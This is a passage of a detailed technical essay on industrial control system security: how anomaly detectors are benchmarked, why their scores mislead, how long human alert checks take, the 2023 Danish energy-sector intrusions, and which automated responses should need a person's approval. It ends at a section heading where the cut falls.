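Researchers mostly test detectors on a few public datasets. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, describes the SWaT dataset as covering seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. Wolsing and colleagues ran GeCo and five earlier detectors on SWaT and three other datasets. Two of these, WADI and BATADAL, cover water distribution and have 14 attacks each, while the third, HAI, covers an electrical testbed and has 50. Each table cell gives the share of attacks detected, then the number of false alarms.

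| Detector | Method | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | Fitted equations and CUSUM | 86%, 4 | 79%, 0 | 90%, 8 | 100%, 0 |
| SIMPLE | Four simple checks | 75%, 18 | 64%, 8 | 88%, 4 | 71%, 4 |
| TABOR | Timed sequences of states | 56%, 27 | 57%, 3 | 46%, 4 | 14%, 2 |
| Invariant | Mined rules that should always hold | 86%, 182 | 43%, 2 | 50%, 12 | 100%, 865 |
| Seq2SeqNN | Neural prediction of the next reading | 75%, 36 | 64%, 7 | 26%, 14 | 14%, 1 |
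| PASAD | Comparison with past signal shapes | 44%, 14 | 36%, 3 | 16%, 51 | 79%, 32 |

GeCo and Invariant detected the same share of attacks on SWaT, but Invariant raised 45 times as many false alarms. Wolsing and colleagues collected 63 handwritten rules that experts had published for SWaT, then removed 14 duplicates and 16 that raised too many false alarms. The remaining 33 detected 53% of the attacks, with three false alarms.

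GeCo's row probably overstates its performance a little, because its developers chose its threshold settings separately for each dataset. A bigger problem is that all the datasets contain far more attacks than a real plant would have. In the version of SWaT prepared for one experiment in *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), attacks make up about 12% of the test points. At that base rate, 99% of the alerts from the detector in the million-event example would be correct, instead of 1%. Frequent attacks also make GeCo's false alarms on SWaT look rare, with four against 31 detected attacks, but those four came in four days. A plant with one false alarm a day and one attack a year would get 365 false alarms for each real one.

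### Scores that hide the delay

The most common scores, including F1, count data points rather than attacks. If an attack lasts 100 seconds, and detector A flags only the first 20 seconds while detector B flags only the last 80, B scores higher because it flags more of the attack. But A warns the operator immediately, and B's alert may come after the time available for recovery has run out.

Wolsing and colleagues point out that long attacks also dominate these scores. One attack on SWaT lasts about ten hours. If the other 35 lasted ten minutes each, a detector that caught only the long one would flag 63% of the attack data while missing 35 of the 36 attacks.

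Some researchers correct for this with "point adjustment", which credits a detector with the whole attack once it has flagged any part of it. The score then ignores delay, so A, B and a detector that fires only in the final second would all get 100%. *PhaseNet++* and Shi and colleagues both decline to use point adjustment. Counting whole attacks, as in the table above, also ignores delay. Invariant and Seq2SeqNN get credit for the first attack on WADI, although they flagged it only at the end, when the plant was already stabilising.

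Point scores can also make a detector look worse than it is. Blakely reports a detection rate of 6% for one disturbance on a real plant, but this is the share of disturbed readings that the detector flagged. Over an hour of readings taken every 30 seconds, 6% is about seven alerts, which an analyst might well notice. To judge whether a detector leaves time to respond, plant operators need the delay from the start of each attack to the first alert, along with the number of false alarms a day. Lenz and colleagues compared ways of sorting continuous sensor readings into categories and found that the choice of score can also change which method ranks best. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) makes the same point about detectors in general.

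### A different plant, season or attack

Blakely tested 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, and on a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely added the same kinds of disturbance to recorded data from both, scaled to each instrument's normal range, and trained each detector separately on each system's data. The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each family flagged, at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The classical family consists of statistical methods such as principal component analysis, which learns how readings usually move together.

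| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable control loop | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Replay of old readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neural detectors lost most of their performance on the real plant, but the classical ones still performed well on five of the seven disturbances that Blakely tried in both settings. Replay attacks went undetected by every family of detectors in both settings, which isn't surprising, because the replayed readings were genuine.

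The two processes differ in other ways besides one being simulated, so the experiment can't show what caused the drop. The real plant was also in steady state in 96% of the recorded segments. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better at plants that often start up, shut down or change products, though the data can't test this. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop with ordinary process data when they took 30 methods from the simulator to two pilot distillation plants. No method was consistently best.

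Detectors can do worse when moved to a new network without retraining. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models on traffic from one industrial testbed and tested them on two other networks. The two best models relied mainly on the broad category of port number (the number that tells a computer which service a message is for). The most influential category was 96 times as common in the testbed's attack traffic as in that of one new network, and 435 times as common as in that of the other. The models had learned a quirk of the testbed, so their strong scores there did not carry over. All of Moore's substation models also got worse on a second testbed, though those that had learned the order of normal messages declined less than the random forest. The problem also occurs outside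 industrial networks. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a model with over 95% accuracy on each of two general network datasets fell below 40% when trained on one and tested on the other.

Training a detector on site can work. GeCo learned the simulated chemical process from five and a half hours of data, then detected all five attacks in the next test without a false alarm. This is encouraging, but five attacks on a simulator are a small sample.

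Seasons also cause difficulty because some normal conditions are rare. A heat network may run at full output for only one cold week a year. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025), which deals with time series in general, warns that methods based on overall frequency tend to misread such short spells as anomalies. Testing on SWaT can't reveal this problem because its seven days of normal operation include no change of season.

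A detector can miss anomalies in a plant that makes several products. If it uses a single model, that model has to accept the normal readings of every product. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) argues that this makes the accepted range wide enough to include subtle anomalies. For example, while the plant is making product B, the model may accept a temperature that is abnormal for B because it is normal for product A. Using a separate model for each product avoids this only if the detector knows which product the plant is making.

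Which detector works best may depend more on the attack than on the plant. When Blakely ranked the detectors from best to worst, the rankings for the same disturbance on two plants agreed better (a median correlation of 0.60) than the rankings for two disturbances on the same plant (0.42 and 0.48). One reason is that each detector measures a particular feature of the data. A detector of sudden changes did no better than chance when Blakely shifted a sensor's readings by a constant amount. It rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, since a healthy sensor always shows some noise. Principal component analysis detected the frozen sensor perfectly. None of these disturbances adapted to the detector, so a determined attacker could presumably evade detection more often.

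### Drift after maintenance and process changes

A detector can also become less accurate while staying at the same site. Suppose a technician replaces the inflow meter in the CUSUM example, and the new one reads slightly higher. The predicted level now rises too fast, and the average error goes from 0.4 mm to 0.7 mm. With an allowance of 0.5 mm, the sum grows by about 0.2 mm per reading, passes the threshold of 1.5 mm after eight readings, and stays above it until someone refits the equation, even though there has been no attack. CISA and its partners list this loss of accuracy, called model drift, among the risks of AI in OT, and note that changes to a production process can cause it.

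Shi and colleagues set a threshold for each of five detectors that flagged 1% of the normal training data from the SWaT testbed. On normal data from the later test period, the same thresholds flagged about 80% of points for four of the detectors and 1.3% for the fifth, GeCo. The physical cause of the increase is unknown, but both sets of data came from the same testbed.

Shi and colleagues found that updating a detector's model of normal operation selectively worked better than updating it constantly. They tested 15 combinations of detector and dataset, with each update using the previous 12 hours of data, and measured the chance that a random attack point scores as more suspicious than a random normal one (50% is guessing). The average was 75.1% with no updates, 75.9% with constant updates, and 80.9% with updates only where the detector's errors had stayed unusually high. Constant updating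 can make a long attack part of the new normal. This happened in some cases with SWaT's ten-hour attack, even though the software paused updates while alarms were frequent. The selective policy had the advantage of hindsight, because it examined the whole recording before deciding where to update. It did not transfer reliably to a plant that works in short batches.

*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) proposes suspending anomaly decisions when conditions change, retraining on normal data from the new conditions, and then resuming. A plant that records changes to its process settings can schedule the retraining in advance. This suits planned maintenance quite well, provided that another detector runs during the suspension and someone checks the new training data. Letting the software trigger the suspension is riskier, because an attack can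 look like a change in conditions.

Network timing can also change without an attack. Lenz and colleagues simulated a wireless link under interference and found that the average time between messages stayed at about 46 milliseconds, while the standard deviation rose from 0.37 to about 1.5. A detector that relies on regular timing can't distinguish such interference from an attack.

### What an alert can tell a person

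A signature alert can include the name of the known attack it matched, and a protocol rule alert can include the forbidden command and the computer that sent it. Many learned models give only a score, so the analyst has to start the investigation from scratch. Lenz and colleagues tested a large language model as a detector on SWaT and found that monitoring the whole process needed more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory they had. When they gave it one stage at a time, it raised alerts almost constantly for most stages and gave no reasons that would help distinguish true alerts from false ones. Better models may overcome these problems.

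GeCo has a separate equation for each reading, so its alert shows which reading differed from the predicted value and by how much. In one SWaT attack, the attacker set a pressure meter to a falsely high value. GeCo flagged that meter and the level of the tank just after it, which narrowed the search to a small part of the plant.

Wolsing and colleagues showed GeCo's alerts for a simple water tank to six practitioners from fields including energy and car manufacturing. Each examined three attacks, and they misinterpreted only one of the 18 cases. They had more trouble with the false alarm, which three recognised as false. Two others said they could find no attack, and might have kept looking in a real control room. One of those two said that people who run a plant would probably know whether the behaviour was expected. The researchers recruited the six from their own contacts, and the participants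 knew the process only from the interview, so the result is better evidence of whether the alerts are readable than of how people would perform on shift.

GeCo can show that the tank level rose faster than the flows allow, but a faulty meter, a leak or a falsified reading could each produce that discrepancy. The response depends on which one it is, so someone has to check other evidence, such as the maintenance log, the network records or the tank itself.

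## How long people take to check an alert

Most of the evidence that would explain an alert is held outside the security analyst's own systems. For example, if a water tank seems to be filling too fast, the analyst may need to check the maintenance log at the plant, ask the process operator whether a pump has just started, and find out the contractor's schedule from the only person who knows it, who may have left for the day. The analyst has to collect some of this information before deciding what caused the alert, and someone else may then have to approve the response.

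### From the analyst to the person who can approve

The first delay comes from missing context. In *Frontline responders*, Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) ran two online surveys of ICS security professionals, with 32 and 20 participants. In the first, 30 participants named the difficulty of telling legitimate from malicious activity as a gap in security, 27 named incomplete knowledge of how the systems work, and 24 said that people don't understand where to find the crucial evidence.

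Some of that evidence doesn't exist. PLCs keep logs mainly for troubleshooting, and one participant complained that the logs leave out basics such as the address a command came from. In the second survey, 15 of the 20 agreed that devices may produce incomplete or inconsistent logs, such as ones with conflicting time stamps. If a PLC's clock is five minutes off, the analyst can't easily tell whether a strange command came before or after the operator started the pump. Analysts also can't always get the evidence that does exist. One participant's main problem was having no authority to log on to devices owned by suppliers such as Siemens or Schneider, which could mean waiting for a supplier's support line at two in the morning.

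The analyst then phones the operator. They are looking at different screens, so they may first have to work out that the network address in the alert belongs to what the operator calls pump 3. *The Agile Incident Response for Industrial Control Systems (AIR4ICS) Framework* (Smith, Janicke and colleagues), which draws on 2019 interviews with incident responders, gives "layer 3 device" as a term that IT and OT staff understand differently. A network engineer typically takes it to mean a router, while a plant engineer may think of a device at level 3 of the Purdue model, such as the historian.

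In the traditional response teams that Smith and colleagues describe, information often passes from one team's manager to another's before it reaches the people doing the work. Even a simple question for the operator then goes through two managers, as does the answer. Teams also tend to call in a specialist only after they notice that they lack one. Smith and colleagues propose putting engineers on the response team from the start and working in short, jointly planned bursts. This would remove some handovers, but at a small plant the control room may need the same engineer.

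The operator may not welcome the call either. A participant in Asiri and colleagues' study said people in fast-paced plants can hesitate to report something suspicious if it means slowing things down.

At night, staff have fewer people to ask and find it harder to be sure who is calling. Markovic (2026), in *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one*, reports on a SANS survey about AI threats to OT. Plants often approve after-hours remote access by phone or radio once somebody recognises the caller's voice, but voice cloning can now imitate that voice. One in five respondents had encountered deepfake-assisted deception aimed at site staff. Calling back on a known number is a simple remedy, but it adds a few minutes and fails if the real person is away from that phone.

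Checking an alert can take much longer when someone has to travel to the site. If an analyst needs a technician to read the water-level gauge at an unstaffed pumping station, and the nearest one is 40 minutes away, a faster analyst makes little difference. With a second water-level sensor that has its own link to the control room, the analyst could check the level in seconds, provided that the attacker doesn't control that sensor too.

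The last handover is to whoever may authorise the response, and a plant may depend on very few people at this point. SANS surveyed 696 practitioners for its latest annual study of ICS security. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure*, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay a response or create severe operational risk. Somebody about to approve cutting off a SCADA server also needs to know whether critical processes can run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, but 40% of respondents didn't know.

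An exercise could show how long people take to check an alert. But in a separate and smaller SANS survey of security leaders, only 58% of exercises required plant managers and frontline staff to attend, compared with 83% for the company's IT security team.

### Alarm limits in the control room

Process plants already have guidance on how often an alarm system should interrupt an operator. It includes EEMUA 191, a widely used guide, and ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation standard that formed the basis of the international standard IEC 62682. The two give similar benchmarks. In normal running, an average of one alarm every ten minutes for each operator, or roughly 150 a day, is very likely acceptable. Two every ten minutes, or about 300 a day, is around the most an operator can manage. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood and recommends that floods occur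 in fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods.

The numbers are rules of thumb based on how long an operator needs to deal with an alarm. ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 define an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. The operator has to notice each alarm, work out the cause, act and then watch whether the process responds. If this takes several minutes, an alarm every ten minutes still leaves some time to run the plant. A message that requires no response isn't an alarm under this definition and belongs in a log or on another display.

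By that test, most security alerts don't belong on the process operator's alarm list. For example, the operator can do nothing useful about an unusual login on an office computer. There can also be far too many alerts. The example detector in the previous section, which produces 1,000 false alerts a day, would alone add about seven every ten minutes. The detectors that Blakely set to about three false alarms a day would fit easily.

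There is still a good case for showing operators a few security alerts. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports that human operators noticed 20% of the incidents in the latest SANS survey, so they are already part of detection. An operator who doesn't know that a level reading may be false could also drain or overfill a tank by trusting it. Unlike "Anomaly score 0.93 on segment 4", an alert such as "Unknown computer has changed the tank's upper limit; check the limit and switch the pump to local control" meets the definition of an alarm, because it is about the process and gives the operator something to do.

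A separate screen for security alerts, like the one in the laboratory factory of Powell and colleagues, keeps them from getting lost among process alarms. An attack that disturbs the process can set off a flood of ordinary alarms just when the security alert arrives. But a separate screen also gives the operator one more display to watch, and on most days it will show nothing.

### Why a ten-minute check can take an hour

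A check that takes ten minutes produces a verdict in ten minutes only if the analyst is free when the alert arrives. Suppose one analyst handles alerts in order, each check takes ten minutes on average, and both the arrivals and the checking times vary randomly. In the standard model of such a queue (random, independent arrivals and exponentially distributed checking times), the average time from arrival to verdict, in minutes, is

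*60 ÷ (6 − alerts per hour)*

The 6 is the number of checks that the analyst can complete in an hour of uninterrupted work.

| Alerts an hour | Share of time the analyst is busy | Average time to verdict | One alert in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 3 hours |
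| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| 6 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

At five alerts an hour, the analyst has ten spare minutes in each hour, but they often come when no alert is waiting. Two or three slow checks in a row therefore build up a backlog that takes hours to clear. On average, an analyst with one alert an hour would finish checking an alert within the 16 minutes that Booz Allen's AI agents took to reach a control network, while one with three an hour would take longer.

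At five alerts an hour, adding a second analyst to the same queue would cut the average time from 60 minutes to about 12. This is expensive, since each analyst would be idle more than half the time. Moving urgent alerts to the front of the queue is cheaper. If urgent alerts are rare, they would take about 18 minutes on average, including the wait for the analyst to finish the current check. This only helps if the software labels the right alerts as urgent.

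The model probably underestimates the delay in a real attack, when alerts tend to arrive in bursts and the analyst who should be checking the next one may still be on the phone about the last. It also excludes any wait for approval after the analyst's verdict.

### Measured delays

The SANS surveys have the most data on real incidents, but they measure time too coarsely to test the queue. In 2026, 34% of respondents reported an incident in the previous 12 months, and defenders detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours. Zorz and Hinton both describe the 41% as a fall from more than half in each of the two previous years, but the earlier report, Christopher (2025), *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, gives 49% for 2025, with 27% detected in under six hours and another 22% within a day.

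The fall since 2025 is about eight percentage points. If everyone with an incident answered the question, the 2025 figure comes from about 73 people and the 2026 figure from about 237. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that detection has slowed.

Christopher also reports that in 2025 respondents contained 25% of incidents less than six hours after detection, another 40% within 24 hours and 13% in two to seven days. Christopher concludes that incidents are, on average, detected and contained within 48 hours. This doesn't follow, because only 49% were detected in the first day, so at most about half could have been both detected and contained in that time.

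The shortest answer on the questionnaire was "under six hours", so a ten-minute check and a five-hour one would be recorded the same way. This is the larger problem for a process with minutes to spare. Containment also includes much more than deciding whether an alert is real. The respondents reported their own incidents, and seven vendors sponsored the survey in 2026. As Hinton notes, several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks, the category that SANS found had caught the most incidents (38%).

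Asiri and colleagues explain where delays come from but don't measure how long they last. They considered interviews or focus groups, which might have produced detailed accounts of particular incidents, but all ten experts they approached declined, citing company privacy policies and worries about revealing weaknesses.

In Booz Allen's simulation, approval came 45 minutes after the alert, while the attacker needed six minutes to take over the domain. But the simulation concerned an office-type network, and Booz Allen sells defences. The 45 minutes presumably included no call to a control room, so the same team could take longer at a plant. The attacker would probably need longer too, because controlling a domain is not the same as controlling a pump. The 45 minutes also combine checking the alert and waiting for the commander. Better tools could shorten the checking, but only a change in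 who may approve what would shorten the wait.

None of these sources measures how long an OT alert takes to get from arrival to verdict. A plant can measure this fairly easily by recording when the alert appeared, when an analyst opened it, when the operator answered and when someone approved or refused the response. Records from a few weeks of ordinary false alarms would show which handover is slowest.

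### Denmark, May 2023

In May 2023, attackers broke into 22 Danish energy companies within a few days, using flaws in the Zyxel firewalls between the companies' networks and the internet. SecurityWeek describes it as the largest attack on Danish critical infrastructure up to that time. The account comes from a report by SektorCERT, a non-profit centre that handles cyber incidents for the country's critical sectors.

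SektorCERT had already told its members to install a fix. According to Conscia, a security supplier, many organisations underestimated the risk, assumed their systems were up to date or didn't know they had the vulnerable devices. On 11 May the attackers targeted 16 companies at the same time and compromised 11 of them immediately.

A single company might have seen only an odd event at one firewall. SektorCERT had an advantage because, according to GBHackers' *20 companies hacked in massive cyber attack*, it runs a network of sensors across its members. When the same odd event occurs at several companies on one day, an innocent explanation is much less likely, so the analyst needs less evidence from each.

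But shared monitoring also adds a handover, because the people who recognise the attack work outside the companies that have to stop it. SektorCERT formed a response team that identified the affected companies, contacted them and worked with their suppliers. A company that didn't know it had the device would first have had to find it.

A second wave of attacks came later in the month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Linked to Unprecedented Attack on Danish Critical Infrastructure* reports that the attackers probably exploited two more flaws, which they may have known about before Zyxel disclosed them. All the organisations hit in this wave had to disconnect from the internet and go into "island mode".

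The Record's *Nearly two dozen Danish energy companies hacked through firewall bug in May* instead describes island mode as disconnecting from the main electric grid. Power engineers use the term that way, but here it more plausibly means disconnecting from the internet. The intruders were coming through internet-facing firewalls, and leaving the electric grid would not have kept them out.

A company can disconnect from the internet before it knows which flaw the attackers used or which of several alerts was right. This is reasonable only if the plant can run without the connection, and many respondents to the SANS survey couldn't answer that kind of question. In Denmark, defenders stopped the attackers before they could affect critical services. The public noticed nothing, although The Record reports significant disruption to the companies' operations. On 30 May, working attack code for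 some of the flaws became public, and attempts against Danish infrastructure rose sharply, which gave defenders many more events to check.

### Whether a language model shortens the check

*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a third of organisations in the latest SANS survey were deploying AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages. Threat and anomaly detection was the most common investment. In language-model triage, a model reads an alert, collects related records, writes a summary and proposes a verdict. Booz Allen recommends that AI agents clear routine alerts. It says that automated malware analysis took minutes instead of up to ten days in its own tests, but analysing a malicious file is quite different from finding out why a water level is rising.

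A small change in checking time can have a large effect on the queue. At five alerts an hour, a summary that shortens the average check from ten minutes to eight cuts the average time to a verdict from 60 minutes to 24. If the analyst instead reads the summary and then checks it against the original evidence, the average check might take 11 minutes, and the average time to a verdict would rise to 132 minutes.

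How much a model can speed up a check depends on why the check is slow. A model with access to the plant's records can quickly match a network address to a pump, line up logs whose clocks disagree and find a contractor's work order. That would supply much of the missing context. It can't recover an address that the PLC never logged or read a gauge at an unstaffed station, and the operator still has to answer the phone.

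Automated analysis also gives analysts its output to check. In the second survey by Asiri and colleagues, 18 of the 20 participants said they often have to decide whether automated alerts are accurate, and 19 thought that automated systems could not handle detection and preliminary analysis alone. A proposed verdict is easier to verify if each statement in it links to the log entry that supports it. Without those links, the analyst has to repeat the analysis or accept the verdict unchecked, and people can come to trust such advice too readily.

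The model could save more time by closing alerts itself. If it closed four out of five, the analyst would receive one an hour and reach a verdict in 12 minutes on average. The remaining alerts would probably be harder, but even if each took 20 minutes to check, the average time to a verdict would be only 30 minutes. However, some of the closed alerts would be real. With about ten real alerts a day, as in the previous section's example, a model that wrongly closed 2% of those would hide about one every five days. A plant can estimate this error by having an analyst recheck a random sample of closed alerts, but real ones are so rare among them that the sample would have to be large or include staged attacks.

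Doubts about such tools are common. Markovic reports that respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats named a lack of AI skills and doubts about trusting the technology as the main limits on using it for defence. In Booz Allen's survey of more than 100 US federal IT and security leaders, 52% named the reliability and accuracy of tools as a barrier. These opinions don't show how often current models are wrong. Lenz and colleagues got poor results from a model, but they asked it to find attacks in raw process readings, so their results don't show how well a model would explain an alert that another detector had raised. A plant could get better evidence by giving a model and its analysts the same alerts, with the analysts reaching their verdicts first, and comparing how often each is wrong and how long each takes.

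## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Once a plant knows roughly how often its alerts are right and how long a check takes, it can decide which actions should wait for the check. The best-known ranking of machines by how much they leave to people comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels of automation, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. Of the three response modes, approval mode is level 5, veto mode is level 6 and automatic mode is level 7.

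A response consists of several jobs, which a single scale doesn't distinguish. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and points out that designers can automate each to a different degree. At the water works, software could collect the readings and rank the alerts by itself, then offer the operator two possible responses. It could even prepare both firewall rules in advance, so that the operator would only have to choose one and press a button to apply it immediately.

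Neither scheme specifies how much automation a designer should choose. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the ten levels more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in process-control simulators, agree with another researcher, Kaber, that such models may poorly describe behaviour in complex systems. The schemes are useful as vocabulary, but choosing how much to automate requires estimating the downsides of each option.

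### When acting at once is better

Suppose software has raised an alert and has one action ready. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is true, *D* the extra harm an attacker does while the action waits for a person to check the alert, and *C* the harm from acting on a false alert. Assume for now that the person is always right.

If the software acts at once, it does needless harm only when the alert is false, at an average cost of (1 − p) × C. If it waits, the delay does harm only when the alert is true, at an average cost of p × D. Acting at once is therefore better when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

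*p > C ÷ (C + D)*

The ordinary losses from a correct action don't affect the comparison, because the plant incurs them either way. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) give a more general test in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. It compares a person with a machine using how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the value of right and wrong decisions, and how common failures are.

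A vendor's remote session to a pump controller at an unusual hour can serve as an example, with invented costs. If the vendor is genuine, cutting the session wastes an hour of an engineer's time, or €500. If an intruder is using the session, ten more minutes of access do an extra €20,000 of damage on average. Cutting the session immediately is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an intruder is above 500 ÷ 20,500, or 2.4%. The example detector whose alerts were real 1% of the time falls below this threshold. Adding the mediocre but independent second detector raised that share to 15%, well above the threshold, so the software should cut the session and let a genuine vendor phone about it.

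The answer changes if the vendor is halfway through updating the controller. Cutting the session might then put the pump out of service for a day and cost €50,000, which raises the threshold to 71%. Cazorla, Alcaraz and Lopez (2015), in *Awareness and Reaction Strategies for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, reviewed response systems and found that most used costs fixed in advance. They recommend recalculating costs from the current dependencies between systems wherever the computers are powerful enough. For the vendor's session, linking the software to the maintenance calendar would supply much of the information needed.

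Suppose an alert indicates that somebody has changed the settings of the relay on a hospital's power line, so that it may no longer open the breaker during a short circuit. Opening the breaker now would remove that danger but put the hospital on its emergency generators. If the generators fail to start one time in a hundred, and a failure would do €20 million of harm, C is €200,000. Waiting ten minutes does harm only if a short circuit happens in that time. If the line has one short circuit a year, and a short circuit would do €5 million of damage without the relay's protection, D is only about €100. The threshold is therefore 99.95%, and the share of alerts that are real is likely to be far lower than that for any detector.

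This result depends heavily on D. If the attacker could cause a short circuit at will, D would be close to €5 million and the threshold would fall to about 4%. The software probably can't determine whether the attacker can do this. A grid operator may not know either, but can look for a third option, such as feeding the hospital from another line before opening the breaker.

### When the checker also makes mistakes

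A real checker sometimes dismisses a true alert or approves a false one. Let *m* be the chance of the first mistake and *f* the chance of the second, and let *M* be the full harm if an attack continues after someone has dismissed the alert. Acting at once is now better when

*p > (1 − f)C ÷ [(1 − f)C + (1 − m)D + mM]*

The table applies this to a checker who dismisses 10% of true alerts and approves 5% of false ones. For the vendor's session, M is €500,000. For the hospital, M depends on how long the altered relay stays in service after the mistake.

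| Case | Threshold, perfect checker | Threshold, imperfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's session | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Hospital, altered relay stays for a month | 99.95% | 82% |
| Hospital, someone rechecks within a day | 99.95% | 99.2% |

Mistakes by the checker lower the threshold whenever a dismissed attack does at least as much harm as a delayed response. In the hospital case, most of the change comes from true alerts that stay dismissed, and reviewing dismissed alerts again the next day removes nearly all of it. This review is a much less drastic remedy than letting software open the breaker.

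If a checker approves everything, f is 1 and the threshold is zero, and waiting for approval adds delay without preventing anything. A check that takes longer than the recovery margin is nearly as bad, because D grows to the full harm of the attack.

### Assigning a mode to each action

Few plants will have good figures for all these costs, but staff can still sort actions by how easy they are to undo, how they affect the process and how much time there usually is to act. Here is one reasonable assignment for the water works and substation.

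| Action | Easy to undo? | Physical effect | Usual time available | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save extra logs and traffic | Yes | None | Any | Automatic |
| Disable an office account | Yes | Normally none | Minutes | Automatic, with an expiry time |
| End an unscheduled vendor session | Yes | Usually small | Minutes | Automatic |
| End a vendor session during booked work | Partly | May leave a device half-updated | Minutes | Approval |
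| Cut the link between office and plant | Yes | None at first | Minutes to hours | Veto, if staff have practised running without it |
| Isolate the SCADA server | Yes, after checks | Operator loses view and control | Varies | Approval by the process operator |
| Restart a controller | Not always | Control stops for a while | Varies | Approval by the process operator |
| Open a breaker or stop a turbine | Often slowly | Immediate | Seconds to hours | Approval, by two people if time allows |

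An action is easy to undo only if staff can easily reverse its effects on the physical process as well as on the network. Staff can reconnect a SCADA server in a minute, but that won't recover water that overflowed while nobody could monitor the tank.

In the lower rows, there may be only seconds to act, which is too short for a person to approve the action. Switching to automatic mode is a poor solution if a false alert could then stop the turbine. It is better to gain time, for example with the earlier alarms and intermediate recovery steps that helped on the testbeds of Abbas and colleagues, and to rely on separate safety equipment if the process still goes out of control.

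### Approving before the attack

A playbook is a written sequence of actions for one type of incident. In a pre-authorised playbook, the people who run the process approve the sequence in advance and state when it applies. At the water works, they might let software block an unfamiliar computer for 30 minutes if it sends a command to the pump's PLC, provided that the tank is between 2 and 4.5 metres and no maintenance is scheduled. Outside those conditions, the software needs a person's approval. The operators can thus work through the decision with the engineer before an incident, when they have time to think, but they have to foresee which conditions matter.

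The countdown in veto mode also has to be worked out in advance. It must be short enough for the action to take effect within the recovery margin, and long enough for operators to notice it and check whether the alert is true. If the recovery margin is 20 minutes and the command and valve together take one minute, a five-minute countdown leaves 14 minutes to spare. But if operators usually need eight minutes to notice and check, a five-minute countdown is effectively automatic mode with a delay. The cancel button should not depend on the network under suspicion, since an intruder there might press it or hide the countdown.

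*Smart Control of Operational Threats in Control Substations* (Lopez, Alcaraz and Roman, 2013) proposes a series of timers for requests that nobody answers. The software sends a serious alarm to an available operator with a light workload and a good record. If the operator doesn't accept the alarm in time, or accepts it but doesn't resolve it, the alarm passes to a supervisor, who also has a deadline. If the supervisor also fails, the software looks for another operator and supervisor.

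A 24-hour simulation assigned voltage alarms to six virtual operators based on their track records. One operator received 114 of the 202 incidents and two others received only 3 and 9, partly because operators who failed early lost their good record and got less work. Virtual operators can't show how real ones would behave, but the result suggests that sending alarms to the most reliable person can overload that person.

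The software needs a rule for what to do while a request is being passed on. If nobody has answered, it should normally hold off on an action that could stop the process and call the next person, but it can go ahead with one that is easily reversed. Often it can also take a smaller action while it waits. If nobody approves isolating the SCADA server, for example, the software could still block the server's connections to the office network and leave the operator's view intact.

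Two-person approval protects against one person's mistake or bad intentions, but it makes refusals and delays more common. If each person wrongly approves 5% of false alerts and their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.25% of them. But if each dismisses 10% of true alerts, at least one of them will dismiss 19%. If each answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time. The errors will be far from independent if both people look at the same screen, so it makes sense to pair a process operator with a security analyst. Two-person approval suits restarting equipment after an attack, because there is usually less hurry.

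Plants also need limits on repeated actions. In the table of thresholds, the threshold for ending a vendor's session was 0.7%, and 1% of the example detector's alerts were real. If followed strictly, the rule would therefore have software act on all of that detector's alerts, including about 1,000 false ones a day, and vendors would be unable to finish their work. The rule treats each alert separately, so it doesn't account for how the harm from repeated interruptions adds up. An attacker could also provoke a response. Cazorla and colleagues warn that always answering the same alert with the same action makes a system predictable and vulnerable to denial of service. A plant might allow software to end two vendor sessions an hour and require approval for any more. A grid company might limit software to isolating one substation at a time.

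The same review favors taking countermeasures one at a time, reassessing the risk after each, over launching them all at once. The water works would first block the unfamiliar computer and cut the whole link only if the strange commands continued. This avoids unnecessary disruption, but each reassessment takes time, and a fast process may not leave enough time for a second step.

### A design with rules, a language model and an administrator

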